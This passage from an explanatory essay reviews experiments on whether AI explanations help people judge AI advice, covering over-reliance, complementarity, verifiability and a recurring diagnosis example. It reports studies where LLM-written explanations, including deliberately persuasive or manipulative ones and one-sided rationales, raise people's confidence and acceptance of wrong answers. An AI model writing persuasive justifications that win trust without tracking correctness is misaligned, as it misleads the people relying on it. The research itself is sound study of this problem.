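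The proof also assumes that the ideal reasoner knows how every combination of findings and recommendations relates to the true diagnosis. The physician doesn't know this, so a table of the model's error rates could still give her information that isn't in this man's record.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend calculating how much anyone could gain from perfect use of the available information before testing an explanation on people. If this gain is very small, no explanation can help much. They then estimate how much of the gain people already achieve, and finally measure how much the explanation improves their decisions.

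They illustrate the calculation with chest X-rays and the decision whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and not doing one scores 0.5. Perfect use of the information would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score of the best fixed policy for all patients. Taken on their own, similar past cases contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP charts. But every explanation contained much less than the original data, so a physician would still have to examine the X-ray herself.

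An explanation is most useful when it directs her to evidence that she has not already taken into account. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of extra information V to someone whose decisions are D as

R(D, V) − R(D)

By this measure, pointing out the fever has no value if physicians already give it its proper weight, but mentioning the amlodipine could be very valuable if they tend to overlook it. An adapted SHAP chart shows which inputs add most to what people's decisions already reflect. In an online experiment, people who saw this chart alongside an ordinary SHAP chart reduced their errors more than those who saw only the ordinary one.

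The method uses a collection of people's past decisions to learn what they miss. It could show that physicians often overlook drugs that cause swelling, but not whether this physician had already considered the amlodipine and ruled it out.

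## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Theory can set a limit on how much an explanation could improve the physician's decisions, but measuring the actual improvement requires experiments. A good experiment has three groups: people who decide alone, people who see a machine's recommendation, and people who see the recommendation with an explanation. The difference in performance between the last two groups shows what the explanation adds. Comparing the third group with the first doesn't isolate the explanation's effect, because most of the difference may come from the recommendation.

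In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. The 20 people who worked alone got 24.6% right. Four other groups of 20 saw an AI's recommendation, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each possible answer. These groups averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. A company could mislead customers by truthfully advertising that people with its explanations were more than twice as accurate as people without help, when the recommendation alone would have done about as well.

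*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

### Early experiments

Some of the first large experiments tested whether people notice a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Seeing the weights of a model with few features helped people predict its estimates for other apartments, but made them less likely to notice when it got the price of an unusual apartment badly wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* attributes this to people concentrating on the model's reasoning instead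 of the case. The physician could make the same mistake by studying the weights for fever and cough without asking whether her patient is unusual.

In a *JAMA* experiment on respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that clinicians also missed faults in models. They showed the clinicians advice from an ordinary model and from models they had deliberately biased. The biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate than they had been without any help. Adding heat maps did not significantly reduce the damage, even though the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

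Disappointingly, explanations did not expose bad models here as easily as they had exposed the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". A bright patch on a chest X-ray is harder to judge than a word, because the physician has to work out what the model found there.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations could produce complementarity. It included the law school experiment whose results Guo and colleagues reinterpreted, and another task in which participants judged whether reviews were positive. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so complementarity had a good chance of occurring. People with the AI sometimes outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. Explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

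Other researchers had been using easier tests of explanations, such as asking people to guess a machine's output or rate how much they trusted it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) checked these methods by having participants judge the fat content of meals from photographs. How well an explanation worked when people guessed the AI's answer did not predict how well it worked when they made the decision themselves. People's trust and preferences did not predict their accuracy either.

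A person can predict a machine's output without judging whether it is right, so she can do well by taking everything in the explanation at face value. The Oregon State participants who predicted the tank's moves had this kind of task.

By 2021 the evidence had made researchers especially pessimistic that explanations could reduce over-reliance on AI. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites five studies, including ones by Bansal's and Buçinca's teams, as evidence that explanations had not substantially reduced it. When the AI was wrong, people still made worse decisions on average than they would have made without the AI.

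*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) later pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The accuracy formula would predict that relative ability matters. Providing an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference, but an average over so many tasks can't rule out that some explanations help with some tasks.

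### More confident but no more accurate

Cohen and colleagues also had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer, then saw an explanation and could change it again. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at each stage. The explanation was either a heat map or text generated by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

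| Stage | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the recommendation | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The recommendation made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence slightly, by a fifth of a point, and did not improve their accuracy. Both increases were statistically significant.

The lack of improvement is striking because participants had plenty of room to improve. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that rate held for these puzzles, anyone who copied its answers would have done far better than 49.8%. The order of the stages may have made the explanations less effective, since people decided whether to accept the recommendation before they saw any reasons for it. But explanations also produced no significant gain in the experiment with separate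 groups, where they appeared with the recommendation.

Unjustified confidence could do harm even when it leaves the immediate decision unchanged. A physician who accepts a diagnosis of pneumonia but remains unsure might order another test or check on the patient again in an hour. If a written explanation removes her doubts without making the diagnosis more likely to be right, she may do neither.

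In the experiment with separate groups, people shown written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right recommendations, but when the AI was wrong they found the right answer only 16.2% of the time. People shown the AI's probabilities accepted 75.8% of right recommendations and corrected 37.5% of wrong ones. The difference in corrections narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the probabilities and explanations came from different AIs. Still, it makes sense that probabilities would help, because they can show that the AI nearly chose another answer, while a written argument for the chosen answer may read the same whether or not the choice was close.

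Participants didn't use all the information in these probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that taking the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise, would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% when people used the probabilities themselves. This calculation was done afterwards on the same people's answers, so the rule needs a fresh test.

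### Explanations that persuade

Language models can write explanations in whatever tone a developer asks for, so *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations lead to worse decisions. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o recommended an answer for each prediction and was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions. Participants saw the recommendation alone or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The extremely persuasive explanations included exaggerated and manipulative language. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

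The researchers expected accuracy to fall as persuasiveness increased, but it did not differ significantly between any groups. People followed the AI significantly more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the recommendation. This effect was smaller for mildly persuasive explanations and seemed to weaken further for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. A hospital therefore can't assume that asking a language model to write neutrally will prevent undue influence.

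Accuracy did not improve when people followed the AI more often, although it normally should when the AI is usually right. To find out why, Marusich and colleagues ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. They found that reliance on wrong recommendations had risen as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Extreme persuasion also made people slower to decide, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

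*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. People judged more of a language model's answers correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written after the answer. False trust was especially high for explanations that argued only in favour of the answer.

Explanations did improve accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, but apparently through the same kind of influence. The experiment tested advice from GPT-5.1, which can process several types of data, or modalities, such as images and text. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, based on photographs and specifications. Some saw only the AI's overall recommendation, while others also saw separate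 recommendations based on the photographs and on the specifications. Half of each group received written explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 61.8% correct | 63.9% correct |
| Separate recommendations as well | 63.1% correct | 66.9% correct |

These are the gains of 2.1 and 3.8 points in appropriate reliance mentioned earlier. In the two comparisons combined, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

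The gain depends heavily on how often the advice was right, which was 75% of the time. If we take the measured rates at face value, explanations added 0.75 × 4.7 points because people followed right advice more often, and subtracted 0.25 × 2.3 points because they rejected wrong advice less often, for a net gain of about 3 points. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same changes would have added 1.2 points. Even the best group was less accurate than someone following every recommendation would have been.

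The statistical evidence for the improvement is also borderline. The improvement was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.025), but a two-sided confidence interval just reaches no effect.

Displaying the separate recommendations from the photographs and the specifications made people more likely to follow the overall advice when the two agreed, even though agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two recommendations agreed. When the two agreed, displaying them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Displaying a disagreement had almost no effect.

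A physician might react similarly if a program told her that the X-ray and the blood results both pointed to pneumonia. This agreement would strongly support the diagnosis if two independent specialists had reached those conclusions, but the support is weaker if one model produced both, because the model may have made the same mistake twice.

### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. People also use AI to help with judgments that are harder to settle, such as which new ventures deserve support. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied such judgments at MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for ventures that address social problems. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners) decided which of 48 proposals for improving health equity met the minimum standard for the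 next round.

Evaluators judged proposals without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each one, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Those with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, such as a missing requirement, the rationale made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the recommendation. When the criteria were subjective, evaluators who saw a rationale followed the recommendation to fail 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation.

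This difference makes sense because an evaluator can check an objective claim against the application but has less evidence for checking a fluent opinion about its quality. Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4's rationales were plausible text and did not reveal how it had reached its recommendation. The physician may therefore need to be most careful with written reasons when the decision involves a value judgment, such as whether an 81-year-old would want intensive care.

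Mouse-tracking data showed that evaluators who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. Close reading may have helped them find mistakes, but they may also have read closely because they already disagreed.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) later analyzed 3,002 screening decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They report that evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those without AI. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve decisions beyond what the recommendations alone achieved. They also found some evidence that the rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that were unconventional but had high potential.

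*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the research, with more negative results. Bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The versions differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI, but in both, rationales were no improvement on the bare recommendation. Both use the panel's opinion as the standard of quality, so we don't know whether any of the rejected ventures would have succeeded.

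### Experts and novices

Experts might benefit more from explanations because they can spot bad reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online in *AI Knows Best?*. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". They saw GPT-4's recommendations, which were right 80% of the time, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted passages, or both.

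| | Recommendation alone | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors: correct overall | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| Online participants: correct overall | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Tutors: wrong when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Online participants: wrong when the AI was wrong | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Tutors: wrong when the AI was right | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Online participants: wrong when the AI was right | 13.4% | 11.5% |

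Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and significantly reduced under-reliance, with no significant overall effect on accuracy. The tutors spent an average of 10.3 seconds on each judgment with written reasons, compared with 5.9 seconds with the recommendation alone. Highlighting also slowed them down, but it had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy.

The over-reliance figures are high partly because they count every mistake that matched the AI's. Many participants would have made the same mistakes without it, since people who had no AI were also wrong on more than half of the questions that the AI got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed measures that avoid this problem, in which researchers ask people for their own answers before showing them the AI's.

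Chen and colleagues conclude that novices over-rely on AI and experts under-rely on it, but the tutors who served as experts had no measurable advantage in skill. Working without AI, they got 69.6% right, compared with 71.4% for the online participants, and their average age was 22. They did reject more of the AI's correct advice, which made them less accurate overall. The experiment tested people with some training who resisted an AI that was better than they were, so it doesn't show what happens when real experts use explanations to catch an AI's mistakes.

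Other evidence on expertise is mixed. Lane and colleagues found that AI advice and rationales had about the same effects on experts and non-experts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites medical studies in which revealing more of an AI's intermediate findings mainly helped people with less expertise. A specialist may already see what an explanation points out, while a novice may not know enough to judge it. A person's job title probably matters less than whether she knows something relevant to the cases the machine gets wrong.

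### Right advice with wrong reasons

An explanation can give the wrong reasons for a correct recommendation. For example, a model might correctly diagnose pneumonia but attach a heat map that highlights the patient's collarbone.

Morrison and colleagues studied flawed explanations in 2023. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, most people who see a flawed explanation of a correct decision try to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubt the decision. Misleading images often persuade people more than mistaken text does, and false text and a false image together can doubly mislead them. If the text and image contradict each other, people are more likely to question the AI's decision.

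An experiment that counts only correct decisions would miss this harm. The physician who accepts the diagnosis treats her patient properly, so her decision counts as correct. But if she invents a medical reason why the collarbone matters, she may look for the same false sign in her next patient. The accuracy measures in Chen's and Marusich's experiments also assess the decision, not what people came to believe about the reasons for it.

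Visible flaws in an explanation can also be useful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* mentions a study in which inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers specifically, which most explanations fail to do. This selective effect depends on the flaws appearing mainly when the answer is wrong, since a physician who rejects every recommendation with a poor explanation will also reject some correct ones.

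### When explanations make people reject advice

Explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted information relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, said explanations led to neither better nor fairer decisions.

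Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people making lending decisions were more likely to override an AI's profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial or the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, which suggests that people preferred not to know they were profiting from discrimination.

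An override that reduces profit isn't necessarily a mistake, since a lender may have good moral and legal reasons not to penalise someone for her sex. If an experiment measures only predictive accuracy, such an override counts as a mistake. But De-Arteaga's result suggests that people can react to a word in an explanation without making fairer decisions.

### A clear improvement on law school questions

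The best result for written explanations comes from the last of three experiments by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty people each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the recommendations, and the researchers fixed its accuracy at 60%. Twenty people saw each kind of support.

| What participants saw | Correct overall | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
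|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People with ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more right advice and corrected more wrong advice, so greater compliance alone can't explain their improvement. They were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. They also gave their explanations the highest ratings for clarity, so in this experiment the explanations people liked were also the ones that helped them.

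The effect is large, but the groups were small. No group answered the questions without AI, so we can't tell whether the explanations produced complementarity or these people would have beaten 60% alone. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrections of wrong advice, which may be a copying error.

The result also depends on the AI's limited accuracy. Suppose the AI became more accurate while people still followed 89.2% of its right advice and corrected 47.5% of its wrong advice. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would get 0.8 × 89.2 + 0.2 × 47.5 = 80.9% of decisions right, barely more than the AI alone. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 85.0% right, which is worse than the AI alone.

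Difficulty alone can't explain why written explanations helped with these questions but not with the visual puzzles. In DARPA's user studies, people benefited from explanations only when a task was hard enough to need them, but the puzzles were extremely hard and the explanations still didn't help. The difference may depend on whether the explanation is easier to follow than the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as much work as doing the reading, and people accepted the AI's answer instead of examining its explanation.

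A written argument about an LSAT question uses the same words as the question, so a reader can compare each step with the text. A written explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes and positions, which the reader must then find in the picture. The income and exam predictions that Marusich's participants made can't be checked in either way. Even if a student's past failures and study hours are all correct, nobody can derive from them whether he passed.

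The type of question can't fully explain the difference in results, because Bansal's team also used LSAT questions and found no significant benefit. When Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that experiment, those explanations helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations. People may also find it easier to spot the weak step when a model justifies its own wrong answer than when an expert has to justify it, though the experiment didn't test this.

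In a secondary experiment, Chan also found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate by complementing private information that the AI lacked. The physician who has seen the swollen ankles is in a similar position, since an explanation could show that the model had no record of them. Chan's participants nevertheless undervalued the explanations, whereas Buçinca's team found that people can like explanations that don't help them.

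### Older models and newer ones

Much of this evidence is about models that are no longer among the best. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bansal, Buçinca and Jabbour did not use today's large language models. Chen's and Lane's teams used GPT-4, Marusich's used GPT-4o, and the text in Cohen's visual puzzles came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to more recent models and got similar explanations and prediction accuracy. They therefore don't expect people to respond very differently to the newer explanations, though they didn't test this. Their expectation is reasonable for a task in which the model can only comment on a short table of facts, but less convincing for logical reasoning, where a better model can produce a better argument.

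Experiments with newer models have had mixed results. GPT-5.1's explanations of car prices made people follow more advice without measurably helping them tell right advice from wrong, much like explanations from older models. ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions helped people follow right advice and correct wrong advice. A newer model alone is therefore not enough to improve judgment, although it may help when people can check the argument.

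As models improve, overall accuracy will become a less useful measure of an explanation, because an explanation that merely persuades people to accept the model's recommendations will raise accuracy more easily. To find out whether an explanation helps a physician recognise the few recommendations that are wrong, researchers would have to report those cases separately and include enough of them to measure a difference. In the used-car experiment, each participant saw only four wrong recommendations.

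## Explanations that let a person check the answer

ChatGPT-5's written explanations helped people reject wrong advice on LSAT questions, but written explanations of visual puzzles brought no gain. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had already proposed a general reason for such differences. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation, which means determining whether it is correct. The argument runs roughly as follows:

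1. To be more accurate than the machine, a person must catch some of its errors without rejecting too much of its correct advice.
2. To catch errors, she has to be able to check the recommendation.
3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which doesn't let her check whether the answer is right.
4. Most explanations therefore won't make the person and the machine together more accurate than either alone.

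The first premise follows from the accuracy formula, but a person who catches an error still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them recognise every correct answer. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the AI. Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches 55%.

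The second premise is too strong. A photographer may override her camera's automatic exposure in snow because she knows it often fails there, without checking the setting for that particular picture. Fok and Weld give this example and accept that such knowledge can produce complementarity. But this knowledge comes from experience with the machine or a table of its errors, and an explanation of a single recommendation rarely adds to it.

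To support the rest of their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and all five achieved complementarity. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, showing the recommendation with a confidence score also achieved it. The pattern is striking, but they classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. They count the LSAT explanations in Bansal's experiment as not allowing verification, although such arguments are among the easier ones to check. A fairer test would vary how easy an explanation is to check and measure the effect on people's decisions.

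### A maze, a proof, a quotation and an X-ray

Suppose a person asks a machine whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If the machine only answers yes, she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but much easier to read. Fok and Weld compare explanations to the certificates that computer scientists use for certain hard problems. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. With 30 points there are 3³⁰ possible colourings, about 206 trillion, but a person can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

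Such a check can sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another route. The check also has to fit the question. If the machine must say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better with the shortest route to each exit, though they would still have to trust that each route was the shortest. The physician has a similar problem when an explanation gives her only the evidence for pneumonia.

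A quoted passage can settle a factual question. If a machine answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader needs nothing else to check the answer. Highlighting works less well for some other tasks. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a machine wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

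A heat map on a chest X-ray directs the physician to a patch but doesn't show whether the patch is an infection or fluid from a failing heart. If the bright area lies outside the lung, she has a reason to doubt the model. But the diagnosis may still be right, and she has to work it out from the beginning, so the explanation has saved her no time.

Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, because whether a drawn route is valid doesn't depend on how the machine found it.

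### When checking is worth the effort

People don't always check an answer when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right.

Here is a simple version of that choice. Let w be the chance that the advice is wrong, B the cost of a wrong decision, S the effort of solving the task and V the effort of checking the advice. Assume that solving and checking never fail, and that a person who finds an error then solves the task herself. Her expected costs are:

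- wB if she accepts the advice
- S if she ignores it and solves the task
- V + wS if she checks it

Checking is better than accepting when V < w(B − S), so the effort of checking must be less than the expected gain from it. Checking is better than solving when V < (1 − w)S, so the explanation must make checking sufficiently easier than solving. The figures below are invented and are in minutes of effort. Unless stated otherwise, the advice is wrong 20% of the time and a wrong decision is as bad as 30 minutes of work.

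| Task | Accept | Solve | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, no explanation (S = 10) | 6 | 10 | – | Accept |
| Hard maze, written directions (V = 5) | 6 | 10 | 7 | Accept |
| Hard maze, drawn route (V = 1) | 6 | 10 | 3 | Check |
| Hard maze, no explanation, errors twice as costly (B = 60) | 12 | 10 | – | Solve |
| Easy maze, drawn route (S = 1, V = 1) | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | Solve |

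The more accurate a machine is, the less reason a person has to check its advice. If the advice on the hard maze were wrong only 2% of the time, accepting it would mean a loss of 0.6, and checking the drawn route a loss of 1.2. A sensible person would stop checking, and nobody would catch the remaining errors. The physician has more reason to keep checking, because a wrong treatment can do harm that far outweighs the time she would save.

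### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, each with four possible exits. Participants had to find the true exit with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments, and people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw a highlighted route or written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

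| Change | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted route, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a highlighted route, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
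| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These figures are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points, so they show the direction and certainty of each effect better than its practical size. The highlighted route clearly reduced over-reliance only in the hard mazes, which took the most effort to solve. Written directions gave the same route but were harder to follow, and they were no better than the recommendation alone. A larger reward also reduced over-reliance.

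In an exploratory experiment, the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors even easier to see. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between a maze that earned 100 credits but came with only the recommendation and one that earned fewer but came with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

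This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the researchers varied the effort and kept the task the same. But the explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong recommendation came with a visible mistake, which no developer of a diagnostic model can promise. A short program could also check these routes, so people are most needed for checks that require knowledge or judgment.

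The team had first tried a more realistic task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted. They stopped two studies early because they saw no large effect. They suggest that even the harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy, since many participants reported skimming or searching for key words. That may be right, but it means the best support for the account comes from a setting the researchers chose after another had failed.

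Vasconcelos and colleagues also mention a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This seems a reasonable request from an emergency physician with a queue of patients.

### When nobody can know the answer yet

A judge deciding whether to release a prisoner wants to know whether he will reoffend in the next two years. A machine might predict that he will, and cite his age, 22, and his three convictions. She can check both against the file, which could expose an error in the data, but she can't check the prediction itself until the two years have passed. Similarly, a physician can check the data behind a prediction that an 81-year-old will survive intensive care, but can't check the prediction until the outcome is known.

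Some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. Suppose 30% of prisoners with a certain record reoffend, and whether each one does depends on events nobody can foresee. The best prediction for each prisoner is that he will not reoffend. That prediction will be wrong 30% of the time, and no explanation can identify in advance which cases those will be.

The usual definition of appropriate reliance can penalise a rational decision because of its outcome. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details and identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other, although the lender could not tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the machine as appropriate when a person should expect it to do better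 than she would. A post signed Jessica on a statistics blog at Columbia University makes the same objection to the usual definition.

The judge most needs to know, by the strategy-graded standard, how often such predictions come true for similar prisoners. Explanations might reveal that a model relies on something absurd, but they can't replace that information.

The breathless man is an intermediate case. He either has pneumonia now or doesn't, so there is a fact to check, even if the physician can't establish it for some hours. An explanation could help by pointing her to a finding she can examine immediately.

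### Checking takes knowledge

Psychologists have found that one member with the right answer to a mathematical puzzle can be enough for a whole group to succeed if, among other conditions, the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations can help people detect a model's errors only in combination with what people already know about the task.

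The proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues starts from the same fact as Guo, Ustun and Hullman's, that an explanation computed only from the model and the case adds no evidence about the true answer. Such an explanation therefore can't help someone who knows nothing about the task to detect errors, just as it can't help an ideal reasoner. Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who has to sort articles by topic but knows no human language. If the machine highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not whether that association is correct.

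Such explanations can therefore help only people who know something about the task but haven't fully used the evidence. They may recognise that an input is irrelevant, or that the model has its effect backwards, for example if it treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend. But their knowledge can also mislead them. In one dataset, people paid to invent reviews of Chicago hotels tended to name the city because they couldn't describe particular streets. A model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake, which a person could wrongly dismiss because it seems absurd.

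To test the role of knowledge, the researchers asked 242 people to judge from someone's age and education whether the person earned more than $50,000. For 106 of them, the researchers renamed the two inputs "feature A" and "feature B". These people agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

The researchers then looked at 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model's prediction matched these beliefs and it highlighted education, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time. When it made the same predictions but highlighted age, which pointed to the opposite prediction, they still agreed 83.6% of the time. When the prediction itself went against their beliefs, agreement fell to 25% or less. They were judging the model mostly by its answer and only slightly by its reasons. The experiment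 used invented profiles and measured agreement, not accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their theorems.

### Does explainable AI work only when nobody needs it?

The Columbia blog post reports a talk in which Ulrike Luxburg argued that explanation methods have useful guarantees only for models so simple that they don't need explaining. Her example was SHAP, which gives each input a single score. This works if a model adds up the separate effects of its inputs. If inputs interact, as when a fever matters more in someone with a cough, an accurate explanation needs extra terms for the combinations. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, plus all the larger combinations. A short chart for such a model averages over so many combinations that it may mean very little.

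The complaint is strong against attempts to summarise a complicated model, but weaker against explanations that provide evidence about the answer. A drawn route, for example, is equally easy to check whether the machine that found it has ten parameters or a trillion. But evidence that settles the matter so quickly is rare in tasks like diagnosis. In a comment under the post, a reader whose thesis was on decision support in acute care says he has yet to meet a clinician who finds SHAP values useful under time pressure.

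### Sources and contradictions in language models' answers

Language models usually give reasons for an answer, even when no one asks. A reader can sometimes check these reasons against other evidence, whether or not they are faithful.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and has been visited by only one spacecraft. Some participants had no help, some read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and some read an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages.

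| | No help | Wikipedia passages | GPT-3.5's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

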